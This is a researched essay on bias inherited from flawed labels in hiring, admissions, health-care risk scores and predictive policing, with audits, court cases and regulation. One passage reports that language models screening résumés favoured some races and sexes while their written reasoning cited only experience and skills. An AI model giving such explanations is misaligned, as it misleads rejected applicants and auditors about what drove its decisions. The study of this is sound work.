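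In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, assigning the applicants' race and sex at random. Women got higher scores than men with similar education, experience and skills, and Black men got lower ones. At a given cut-off, these differences changed the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. That is small for one applicant, but it would change a thousand or more decisions for an employer with 100,000 applicants.

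In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate had removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the task more like real recruitment by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. These differences appeared in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as in open ones.

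The reasoning that models wrote out before giving a decision gave no sign of the bias, even when the résumé had no telling name and the model could infer race only from something like the candidate's college. A rejected white man who asked for the reasons would therefore have read about his experience and skills, and would have had no ground for contesting the decision as race or sex discrimination. The bias shows up only when someone submits many pairs of résumés that differ in these cues alone. An auditor who looked only for the traditional kind of discrimination could also have missed it, because it ran in the opposite direction to the bias at St George's.

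Karvonen and Marks located the directions in a model's internal activations that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the model was running. This brought the differences below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The remedy requires access to the model's internal activations, which applicants and most employers do not have.

An employer can also combine a language model with its own records. The language model turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing the text, and a simpler model learns from past decisions how to convert these numbers into a score. Isley and colleagues tested this method on 1,112 real applications to a large master's programme in public policy for 2025–26. Admissions officers had given each applicant between 4 and 20 points. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then altered them by raising each man's score and lowering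 each woman's by a random amount that averaged b points. They trained a model on the altered scores, using about 1,000 numbers for each applicant and no column for gender.

To measure the model's bias, they had a language model produce a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and the like. The bias is the average difference between the scores of the two versions. They proved that, if the spoiling depends only on gender, a model that predicts the spoiled scores as well as its inputs allow has a bias of

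bias with correct labels + 2b × D,

where D is the amount by which switching from the female to the male version raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the embeddings contained no trace of the switched cues, D would be 0 and the model would inherit nothing. It was 0.91. Spoiling the scores by one point in each direction therefore gave the male version about 1.8 extra points. When b was 2.5 and the programme admitted the top fifth, hardly any women got in, and the admitted class had lower true scores.

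The first term in the formula was also not zero. With the officers' scores unaltered, the model favoured the female versions by 0.64 points, although with a wide margin of error. The officers do not seem to have been the source, because the researchers found no significant difference between their scores for men and women after accounting for detailed measures of merit. The more likely explanation is the one the researchers propose for Amazon, that the embeddings missed something relevant and the model used gender in its place.

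### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants are now challenging such software in court. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to many employers, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. The court had to decide early on whether an applicant could sue the supplier, since the employers make the hires. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the judge did not consider Workday an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the judge found that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, because they had given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

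On 16 May 2025 the court conditionally certified a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for conditional certification is low. Mobley had to allege a "unified policy", and the use of Workday's recommendation system to score and rank applicants met that requirement. People who thought the software had affected them could join until 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*.

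Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that Workday could cite two federal appeals courts that had said so, but the court let the age claim continue. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that on 22 June 2026 the judge also refused to remove the California law claims from the case, ruling that Workday's headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a final ruling on the merits. After three years of litigation, the court had settled who could sue and under which laws, but had not decided whether the software discriminated.

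The case differs from an ordinary appeal because someone who claims disparate impact does not have to find out why the software rejected them in particular. The claimants can compare the results for many applicants, which none of them could have done with only their own rejection letters. That is closer to an outcome audit than to contesting a decision in the narrow sense. The comparison could establish that older applicants fare worse, but finding out whether past selections are the reason would require investigating how Workday built its tools.

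### Scoring on a rubric before fitting to past choices

Isley and colleagues assume that nobody can obtain better labels, so they propose changing the model's inputs. They read the programme's evaluation guidelines, watched evaluations and took part in committee discussions, and worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 measures that the staff considered important. These cover things like coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters, but not group membership.

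Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored every application on each measure, and people reviewed the results to resolve disagreements between human and automated assessments. These scores, which the researchers call a rubric embedding, replace the 1,000 uninterpretable numbers. A model first learns from the past decisions at this stage, and all it can learn is how much weight to give each of the 396 measures. It ranks new applicants with those weights.

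When the researchers trained this model on the spoiled scores, the male and female versions of an application got virtually the same result, no matter how much bias they had added. The classes it admitted were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores. A model given both the rubric and the original embeddings predicted the spoiled scores better but the true scores worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulated arrests, while this study used real applications with artificial bias.

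The rubric also revealed much less about gender. On the ranking measure that Ceccon and colleagues used for proxies, where 0.5 is chance, a model predicting gender scored 0.996 with the original embeddings and 0.617 with the rubric. Making names and pronouns neutral before embedding the documents was much less effective. A model could still score 0.813, presumably because of many small differences in what people had done and how they wrote about it.

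The researchers tried two other corrections. One makes the embeddings uncorrelated with gender, which pushes the proportions of men and women in the admitted class towards those in the applicant pool, even if one group is better qualified. The other averages the scores of each applicant's male and female versions. This guarantees that both versions are treated equally, but here it also removed the female versions' 0.64-point advantage, which had been making up for missing information. The resulting class had fewer women and weaker academic preparation than the one the rubric produced.

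The experiment's design favours the rubric, because the added bias depended only on gender, which the rubric nearly removes. Past selectors may instead have overvalued something that more men than women have. Isley and colleagues simulated this by rewarding applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering. The male and female versions of each application still scored the same, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew, because the rubric includes degree subject and the model learned to overvalue it. A rubric at St George's would have removed surnames and the 15 points attached to them, but it might well have kept resits.

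They acknowledge this limitation, and also that building a rubric takes resources and that they tested it on one programme.

For an applicant who wants to contest a decision, though, the rubric has another advantage, because the applicant can recognise and dispute its entries. If the model has recorded four years of relevant work as two, the applicant can point to the mistake. But the weight on work experience still comes from the old decisions, and the applicant cannot check that.

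### Re-scoring every decision

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, in effect proposes repeating Collier's test for every applicant. Audits often compare groups, as New York City's bias-audit law requires. Such a comparison can show that a system disadvantages women without identifying any woman it wrongly rejected. Barach argues that reviewers and rejected candidates need to know which decisions to reopen.

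An auditor begins by dividing the features into legitimate qualifications and "protected proxies", by which Barach means the protected characteristics themselves and their close stand-ins. The system scores the applicant as usual. The auditor then sets the protected features to the values of the favoured group, leaves the qualifications alone and has the system score the applicant again. The difference is the counterfactual shift:

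Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where s(x) is the original score and s(x′) the new one. A negative shift means that the protected features lowered the applicant's score. If the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off, the auditor flags the decision for human review. Finally, a simple linear model that approximates the system estimates how many points each protected feature contributed. The auditor needs only two queries per applicant and no access to the inside of the system.

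Barach tested this on logistic regressions he trained as stand-ins for a commercial hiring product, using two public datasets. One was Adult, a standard set of American census records, in which an income above $50,000 stood for advancing to the next round. The other, COMPAS, comes from criminal justice. On Adult, changing the protected features reversed 8.0% of decisions. Rejections that became acceptances made up 0.9% of all decisions, so the other reversals, about 7%, must have gone from acceptance to rejection. That is strange, because the test is supposed to give everyone the favoured group's values.

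The main result is that the size of the shift identified reversed decisions with a score of 0.963 on the same ranking measure, while knowing only an applicant's group scored 0.672. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that this same test reverses, so the result is little evidence that the test finds discrimination. Nor does an auditor need the size of the shift to find the reversals, since the auditor has both scores and can see which decisions changed. The figures on saving reviewers' time have the same problem. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts uncovered 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, but reviewing the 8% that were reversed would, by definition, uncover all of them.

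The explanations can also leave out much of the cause. In Barach's worked example, the model gave an applicant 28.1 points and rejected her. With the protected features changed, she would have scored 66.3 and advanced. The explanation attributes 9.8 points to her sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of 21.5 points out of a shift of about 38. The shift is calculated from the system itself and the explanation from the linear approximation, so the two need not agree. She would still have good grounds for a review, because the reversal does not depend on the explanation, but she could not rely on the breakdown.

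The audit can entirely miss label bias that works through qualifications. Barach corrected every flagged decision on the Adult dataset, which raised the rate at which women advanced from 0.078 to 0.449 of the men's rate. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Barach attributes the remaining gap to differences between the groups in qualifications such as education and weekly working hours. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in what the label measures, and some may come from past discrimination in pay. The audit holds these qualifications fixed, so in either case it does not flag a woman whom the model rejects because of her working hours.

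## Health care: past spending used as a measure of need

The best-known audit of a biased label concerns a score that American hospitals and insurers used, which was trained on medical bills. A bill seems a much safer label than the selectors' judgments used at St George's, because selectors can be prejudiced, while a bill records an amount of money, not an opinion of the patient.

The score helped select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so a hospital has to choose whom to enrol. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined how one large academic hospital used a commercial score to make this choice. They cite industry estimates that such tools were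 applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The model used data from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw further information from the patients' records and considered whether to enrol them.

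The model was meant to predict patients' need for care, since the hospital assumed that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. But it was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

### Why cost seemed a reasonable label

Insurers have accurate records of spending for all their patients, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Sicker people also cost more on average. And care management is partly meant to save money, so it makes some sense to offer it to the people who will cost the most. The rest of the industry also used cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

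But a bill records only the care someone received. A person who is ill but has no transport, can't take time off work or distrusts doctors will have a smaller bill than someone equally ill who sees a specialist every month. Everyone in the hospital's data had insurance, yet care for Black patients still cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

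Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes of the lower spending on Black patients, including poverty, discrimination by doctors and mistrust of the health system. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The researchers cannot separate these causes with their own data. Whatever the causes, the bills accurately recorded unequal care, so a model that predicted them well would rank Black patients too low on need.

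### The audit, step by step

The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients. Many patients appear in more than one year, so the records cover about 100,000 patient-years, 11.9% of them for Black patients.

The score predicted costs, the label it was trained on, about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who tested the model on held-out cost data would have found little wrong with it.

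Selection rates do not show whether the score took full account of how sick patients were, but comparing them would have been even more reassuring. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, well over their share of the sample. About 4.5% of Black patient-years were above it, compared with 2.8% of white ones, so an auditor who applied the 0.8 ratio from employment law would have seen no disadvantage to Black patients. But Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients.

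The central step was therefore to hold the score fixed and compare health. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, the score is unbiased in this sense when

E[H | R, white] = E[H | R, Black],

meaning that white and Black patients with the same score are, on average, equally ill. For H, the researchers counted active chronic conditions in the patients' health records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. So a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to reach the threshold.

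Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. In other studies, a difference of that size corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality.

To express the gap as a number of places, the researchers simulated replacing a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, repeating this until the next pair were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but it is not a prediction of whom a better model would select. The swaps brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the threshold may have been just as sick. They also relied on health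 outcomes not yet known when the model calculated the scores.

Retraining gives a more realistic answer. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, all without race, to predict different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained on two-thirds of the data and looked at the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

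| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the label, from cost to health, nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The change also cost the hospital little by its own financial standard, because the patients the health model selected accounted for almost as much avoidable spending as those the cost model selected, though less total spending. Avoidable spending is the relevant measure because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home.

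### How much the doctors corrected

The hospital's doctors could use their knowledge of a patient and the medical record, as well as the score, when deciding on enrolment. Many proposals recommend this kind of human review. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black.

To find out what the doctors had contributed, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolment without them. They randomly chose as many people from each percentile of the score as had actually been enrolled. The resulting group was 18.3% Black. The doctors' choices were therefore associated with an increase of 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance (P = 0.83). Enrolling the same number of people according to the worst predicted health would have produced a group that was 29.2% Black, so by this measure the doctors' choices closed about a twelfth of the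 gap between random selection and selection by predicted health.

The score limited whom the doctors considered, but that explains only a small part of the result. In another simulation, the researchers again kept the number of people from each percentile the same but picked those with the worst predicted health, which made the group 26.9% Black. Most of the correction was possible without enrolling anyone from a lower score band.

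The doctors may still have been able to recognise sick patients. Enrolment also depended on where a patient's doctor practised, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous. Doctors may also have had good reasons, not recorded in the data, to think that a less sick patient would benefit more. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could result from undertreatment. Nobody asked the doctors in this study, so that remains a guess. But even a well-informed doctor could miss the bias, because doctors review one patient at a time and the bias was an average difference of one chronic condition between two groups.

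### A correct bill and a correct score

Suppose Denise, a Black woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys, lives far from the nearest specialist and often misses appointments. Her care cost $6,000 last year. The model predicts that it will cost $7,000 next year, which is far below the threshold for automatic enrolment, and the prediction turns out to be correct.

If Denise asks to see her file, she will find that every visit and charge is correct. The prediction of her bill is correct too. She can't point to an error in the data or the prediction, because the mistake is using the predicted bill to measure how ill she is.

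She would learn from a counterfactual explanation that her score would have been higher if her care had cost more last year. This is absurd as advice, because her problem is that she gets too little care. It also gives her no reason to suspect discrimination. Collier's test at St George's would show nothing here, because the model does not take race as an input.

New evidence could help Denise, as a work trial could help Lena. If Denise's score is above the 55th percentile, her doctor might look at her kidney tests and enrol her anyway. But she would have to know there was a decision to contest, and a patient who is never invited to a programme may not realise that anyone considered her for it.

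The researchers could find the problem because they had the scores, the bills and the health records of almost 50,000 people. They point out that outsiders seldom get this kind of access to a commercial algorithm.

### Better labels, and what they still miss

After Obermeyer and colleagues finished their analysis, they contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, leaving the features and the training process unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

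The hospital's data are more than ten years old, and a successful trial in 2019 does not show which label any particular hospital's score uses today. The method is still useful because it works for any score if the auditor can find a second measure of the target.

That second measure can also be flawed, because diagnoses, like bills, depend on access to care. Ceccon and colleagues give underdiagnosis, caused by poor care and barriers to access, as a standard example of label bias in medicine. If nobody has tested Denise's kidneys, her record lists two chronic conditions when she has three. A model that learns from such records will underestimate the needs of people like her, and testing it against the same records will not reveal the error. The label in the retraining experiment had a similar problem, because it was a count of conditions that flared up during the year, and a flare-up leaves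 no record if the person never sees a doctor about it.

If doctors miss more illness in Black patients than in white ones, the true difference at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, so this objection does not justify using cost as the label. It does weaken the claim that a model trained on diagnoses is fair, and it applies to the 84% figure, which was also measured using recorded conditions.

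Other labels have different flaws. Poor access to care may raise avoidable costs, because people without a regular doctor end up in the emergency department. Laboratory results do not rely on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who were tested. A hospital could check each candidate label by inviting a random sample of its patients for examination, including those who rarely come in, and comparing the results with the label. That would take time and money, though far less than examining everyone.

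*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a measure called AEq that developers can use to compare labels in advance. It is based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients classed as high-risk by predicted total costs, AEq differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When patients were classed by predicted chronic conditions instead, the difference in the high-risk group was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16), which supports the 2019 finding. Among lower-risk patients, however, AEq still differed significantly by race. Missing diagnoses are one possible reason, since they would make some sick people look healthy, but AEq alone cannot establish that.

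Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the same case to study which features to include when the label is biased. Their theorem on leaving out a feature would apply, for example, if people who live near a specialist clinic get regular treatment, which makes them healthier than otherwise similar patients but also makes their care cost more. A hospital with only billing data could then improve a linear model by leaving out distance to the clinic, but it would need some information about health to know which features to leave out.

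### American rules on patient-care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) added a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations that use such tools must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination. This duty works better against a biased label than an appeal does, because the hospital has to look for the problem itself. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include the section on tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

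Hospitals are losing a source of information that could have helped with this duty. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, developers of certified health-record software had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool the software offered. These included the data the tool had learned from, how the developer had validated it and its known risks. If a hospital had learned that a developer validated a measure of "need" against spending, it would have had a reason to ask questions. Only the software's users received this information, so patients did not see it.

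In October 2026 the federal office responsible for health software (ONC) removed the disclosure requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Most of the new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect in late December, and the rest on 1 January 2027. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports the savings the government expects from the whole rule. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had criticised the proposal for weakening oversight, since the disclosures were the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

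On 23 July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also announced the end of liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS issued the rule without inviting public comment, and it took effect immediately (LeadingAge, 2026). Investigators may still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. The care-management score did not use race, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe its bias as inadvertent. Someone who complained to HHS under Title VI about a similar score would now have to show intent, and comparing the health of patients with the same score cannot do that by itself.

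## Policing and bail: arrests used as a measure of crime

Arrest records have the same weakness as medical bills, which reflect access to care as well as illness. An arrest depends on what someone did and also on whether the police saw it or followed it up. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the two parts multiply:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest, given an offence).

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group but 50% in the other. The arrest rates will be 30% and 20%, and a model trained on arrests will correctly predict that difference, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

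Police forces have used such models to decide where to patrol. Courts use them to help decide whom to release before trial and how severely to sentence.

### Comparing arrests with what people did

Estimating the second factor requires a record of offending that does not come from the police. Mitchell and Caudy (2013), in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, used a national survey that followed 8,901 young Americans from 1997 to 2009 and asked them about drugs, other offences and arrests. A drug offence was reported by 57.0% of Black respondents and 63.4% of white respondents, and 16.0% of Black respondents reported selling drugs, compared with 22.0% of white respondents. Yet 10.4% of Black respondents had been arrested for a drug offence, compared with 6.8% of white respondents.

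Before any adjustment for offending, Black respondents' odds of a drug arrest in a given year were 13% higher than white respondents' at age 17, 83% higher at 22 and 235% higher at 27. Adjusting for drug use, drug sales, violence, property crime and carrying a gun removed only about 15% of the disparity. Black respondents were also more likely to live in inner-city neighbourhoods with gangs, where police patrol heavily, but adjusting for this as well explained almost none of the remaining disparity.

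Mitchell and Caudy had no direct measure of police bias, so they inferred it from the racial gap in drug arrests that their other measures did not explain. Differences in how people buy drugs could account for some of that gap. According to *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use*, Black people made up 13% of the past year's cannabis users and accounted for 23% of the drug arrests those users reported, but they also made 24% of the purchases. Frequent small purchases give the police more chances to notice a buyer. This weakens the case for deliberate discrimination, but arrests are still a poor label for drug use because they would exaggerate how much more one group uses drugs.

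Speeding allows a cleaner comparison, because a phone can record how fast someone drove. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues matched data on 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to the state's records of speeding violations. The Lyft app transmitted each driver's location and speed every 10 seconds (Beckwith, *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*). At the same speed, drivers from ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers. Accident and reoffending rates did not explain the difference.

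For violent crime, by contrast, arrests matched reports to the police fairly well. In a 2018 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of victims, Black people made up 29% of violent offenders and 35% of the offenders in incidents reported to the police. They made up 33% of people arrested for violence.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found the reverse of the drug pattern for violent offences. They studied offences known to the police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and robbery (36% and 19%), and small for murder (73% and 67%).

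Much of this came from where people lived. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into assaults on Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. A model trained on arrests from both cities would underestimate violence in Memphis. So nobody can assume that arrest labels are always biased against the same group, or correct them with one adjustment for race.

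### Two districts with equal crime

When police also use arrests to decide where to patrol next, an old difference in patrols can perpetuate itself. Suppose a city has 100 patrols a week and, for historical reasons, sends 60 to Riverside and 40 to Hillside. Crime is equally common in both districts, and each patrol records one offence wherever it goes. The first week's records show 60 offences in Riverside and 40 in Hillside.

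If the city allocates next week's patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it sends 60 and 40 again, gets the same records, and never changes the split. Anyone who checks the forecasts against the new records will find that they match exactly. If the city instead sends every patrol to the district with the higher count, Riverside gets all 100. Police then record no crime in Hillside, so later records cannot reveal the mistake.

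The city could find that the districts are equal by dividing offences by patrols, which gives one offence per patrol in each district. But it would have to know which offences its patrols had discovered, and it would need at least some patrols in Hillside.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) adds chance to this account. In its model, an urn contains red and black balls that stand for past recorded crimes in two districts, one colour for each. Each day someone draws a ball at random and sends the only officer to the district of that colour. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

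If crime rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution, with the starting numbers of red and black balls as its two parameters. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black will usually settle between 50% and 70% red. One that starts with 3 red and 2 black could settle at almost any share. More starting data makes the outcome more predictable but not more accurate, because the average is 60% in both cases.

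Suppose a model divides police visits between two districts in proportion to the crimes recorded in each. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district's share of visits eventually approaches 100%. Each visit there adds slightly more recorded crime on average, which leads to more visits and so to more recorded crime.

Real police records also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive wherever the officer happens to be. If λ is the first district's fair share of patrols, Ensign and colleagues show that its actual long-run share is

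x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ],

where κ is the weighted rate of residents' reports from both districts together, divided by the weighted difference in the crime that patrols discover. With rates of 10% and 11%, the first district should get 47.6% of patrols. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula gives it 46.4%, which is close enough. If reports have only a tenth of the total weight, it gets 37.6%, and with a hundredth it gets 9.0%. The loop therefore matters most for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug possession. Ensign and colleagues also give a way to adjust the incoming data so that the system learns the true rates.

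### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The best-known simulation used the forecasting method of PredPol, a company that sold software to police forces. PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a good objection to the analogy: seismographs pick up earthquakes wherever they happen.

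In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac estimated where drug use occurred by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the census. They found that estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would nevertheless have sent patrols to the areas with many arrests and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they went, the forecasts for those areas rose further above the forecasts for the rest of the city.

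The Oakland results depended on national rates of drug use holding in Oakland and on people using drugs where they lived, and the 20% was a guess. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that roughly 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most people use drugs indoors. She adds that the loop would arise even if the estimated locations were wrong. A more serious limitation is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use the company's actual predictions. Burglary victims often call the police, so a forecast of burglaries should be less affected by this loop.

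PredPol's developers ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which human analysts chose where to patrol on some days and the algorithm chose on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. But the analysts may have been using the same skewed records as the algorithm. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine how patrols changed with long-term use.

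Their own study simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with "hot spots" policing, in which police go where recorded crimes are densest. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in their neighbourhood, and in half of the eight scenarios residents also reported 40% of crimes. PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven scenarios, and in five it had the smallest average gap in police numbers between Black and white neighbourhoods. But patrols became more uneven across neighbourhoods in all eight. A city that replaces forecasting software with simple crime maps may therefore still have the same problem.

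PredPol's method moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it used only aggravated assaults, and usually towards white ones when it used all recorded crime. This corrects the assumption that every such system behaves as in Oakland. But Semsar and colleagues treated the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes, and assumed that residents everywhere were equally likely to report one. Their simulation can therefore show only what a feedback loop adds to the records, not discrimination that was already in them.

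Residents would struggle to contest any of this. A patrol forecast is not a decision about a particular person, so nobody in Riverside has a decision to appeal. Someone arrested for drug possession can dispute the arrest, but if the drugs were theirs, the record is correct. The arrest data are skewed because they omit drug offences by people in Hillside whom nobody searched.

### COMPAS and the argument over its errors

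COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. It found that, among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded from these false positive rates that the tool was biased.

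The developer, Northpointe, replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with high scores were rearrested at similar rates. Both sides were factually correct, and later research proved that a tool generally cannot meet both standards when rearrest rates differ between groups.

Fogliato and colleagues criticise both sides for counting a rearrest as a new offence and the absence of one as good conduct. Many of the technical papers that reused ProPublica's data did the same. The two groups from the start of this section show how much this choice can matter. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and a tool flags 400 in the heavily policed group and 200 in the lightly policed group.

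| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People with a rearrest | 300 | 200 |
| People flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Rearrests among those flagged | 180 (45%) | 90 (45%) |
| Reoffenders among those flagged | 240 (60%) | 180 (90%) |
| False positive rate, by rearrest | 31% | 14% |
| False positive rate, by reoffending | 27% | 3% |

The tool passes Northpointe's test, since 45% of the flagged people in each group are rearrested. Measured by actual offences, it fails badly, because it flags people in the lightly policed group only if they are very likely to reoffend. On ProPublica's test, one group's false positive rate is about twice the other's, but the true ratio is eight to one. For violent offences, where police in some places catch a smaller share of Black offenders, the correction could go the other way. Nobody can work out the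 correction for Broward County from the scores and rearrests alone.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis challenged his COMPAS score in court. Wisconsin had charged him over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge referred to his high risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

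The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the information behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records. Judges could keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Reports containing a score had to carry written warnings, including that the formula was secret and that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS rated minority offenders' risk too high.

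Stewart contrasts the case with *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), in which the American employment regulator won a $365,000 settlement over software that filtered out older job applicants. The regulator could compare the software's results across many applicants, but Loomis had only his own.

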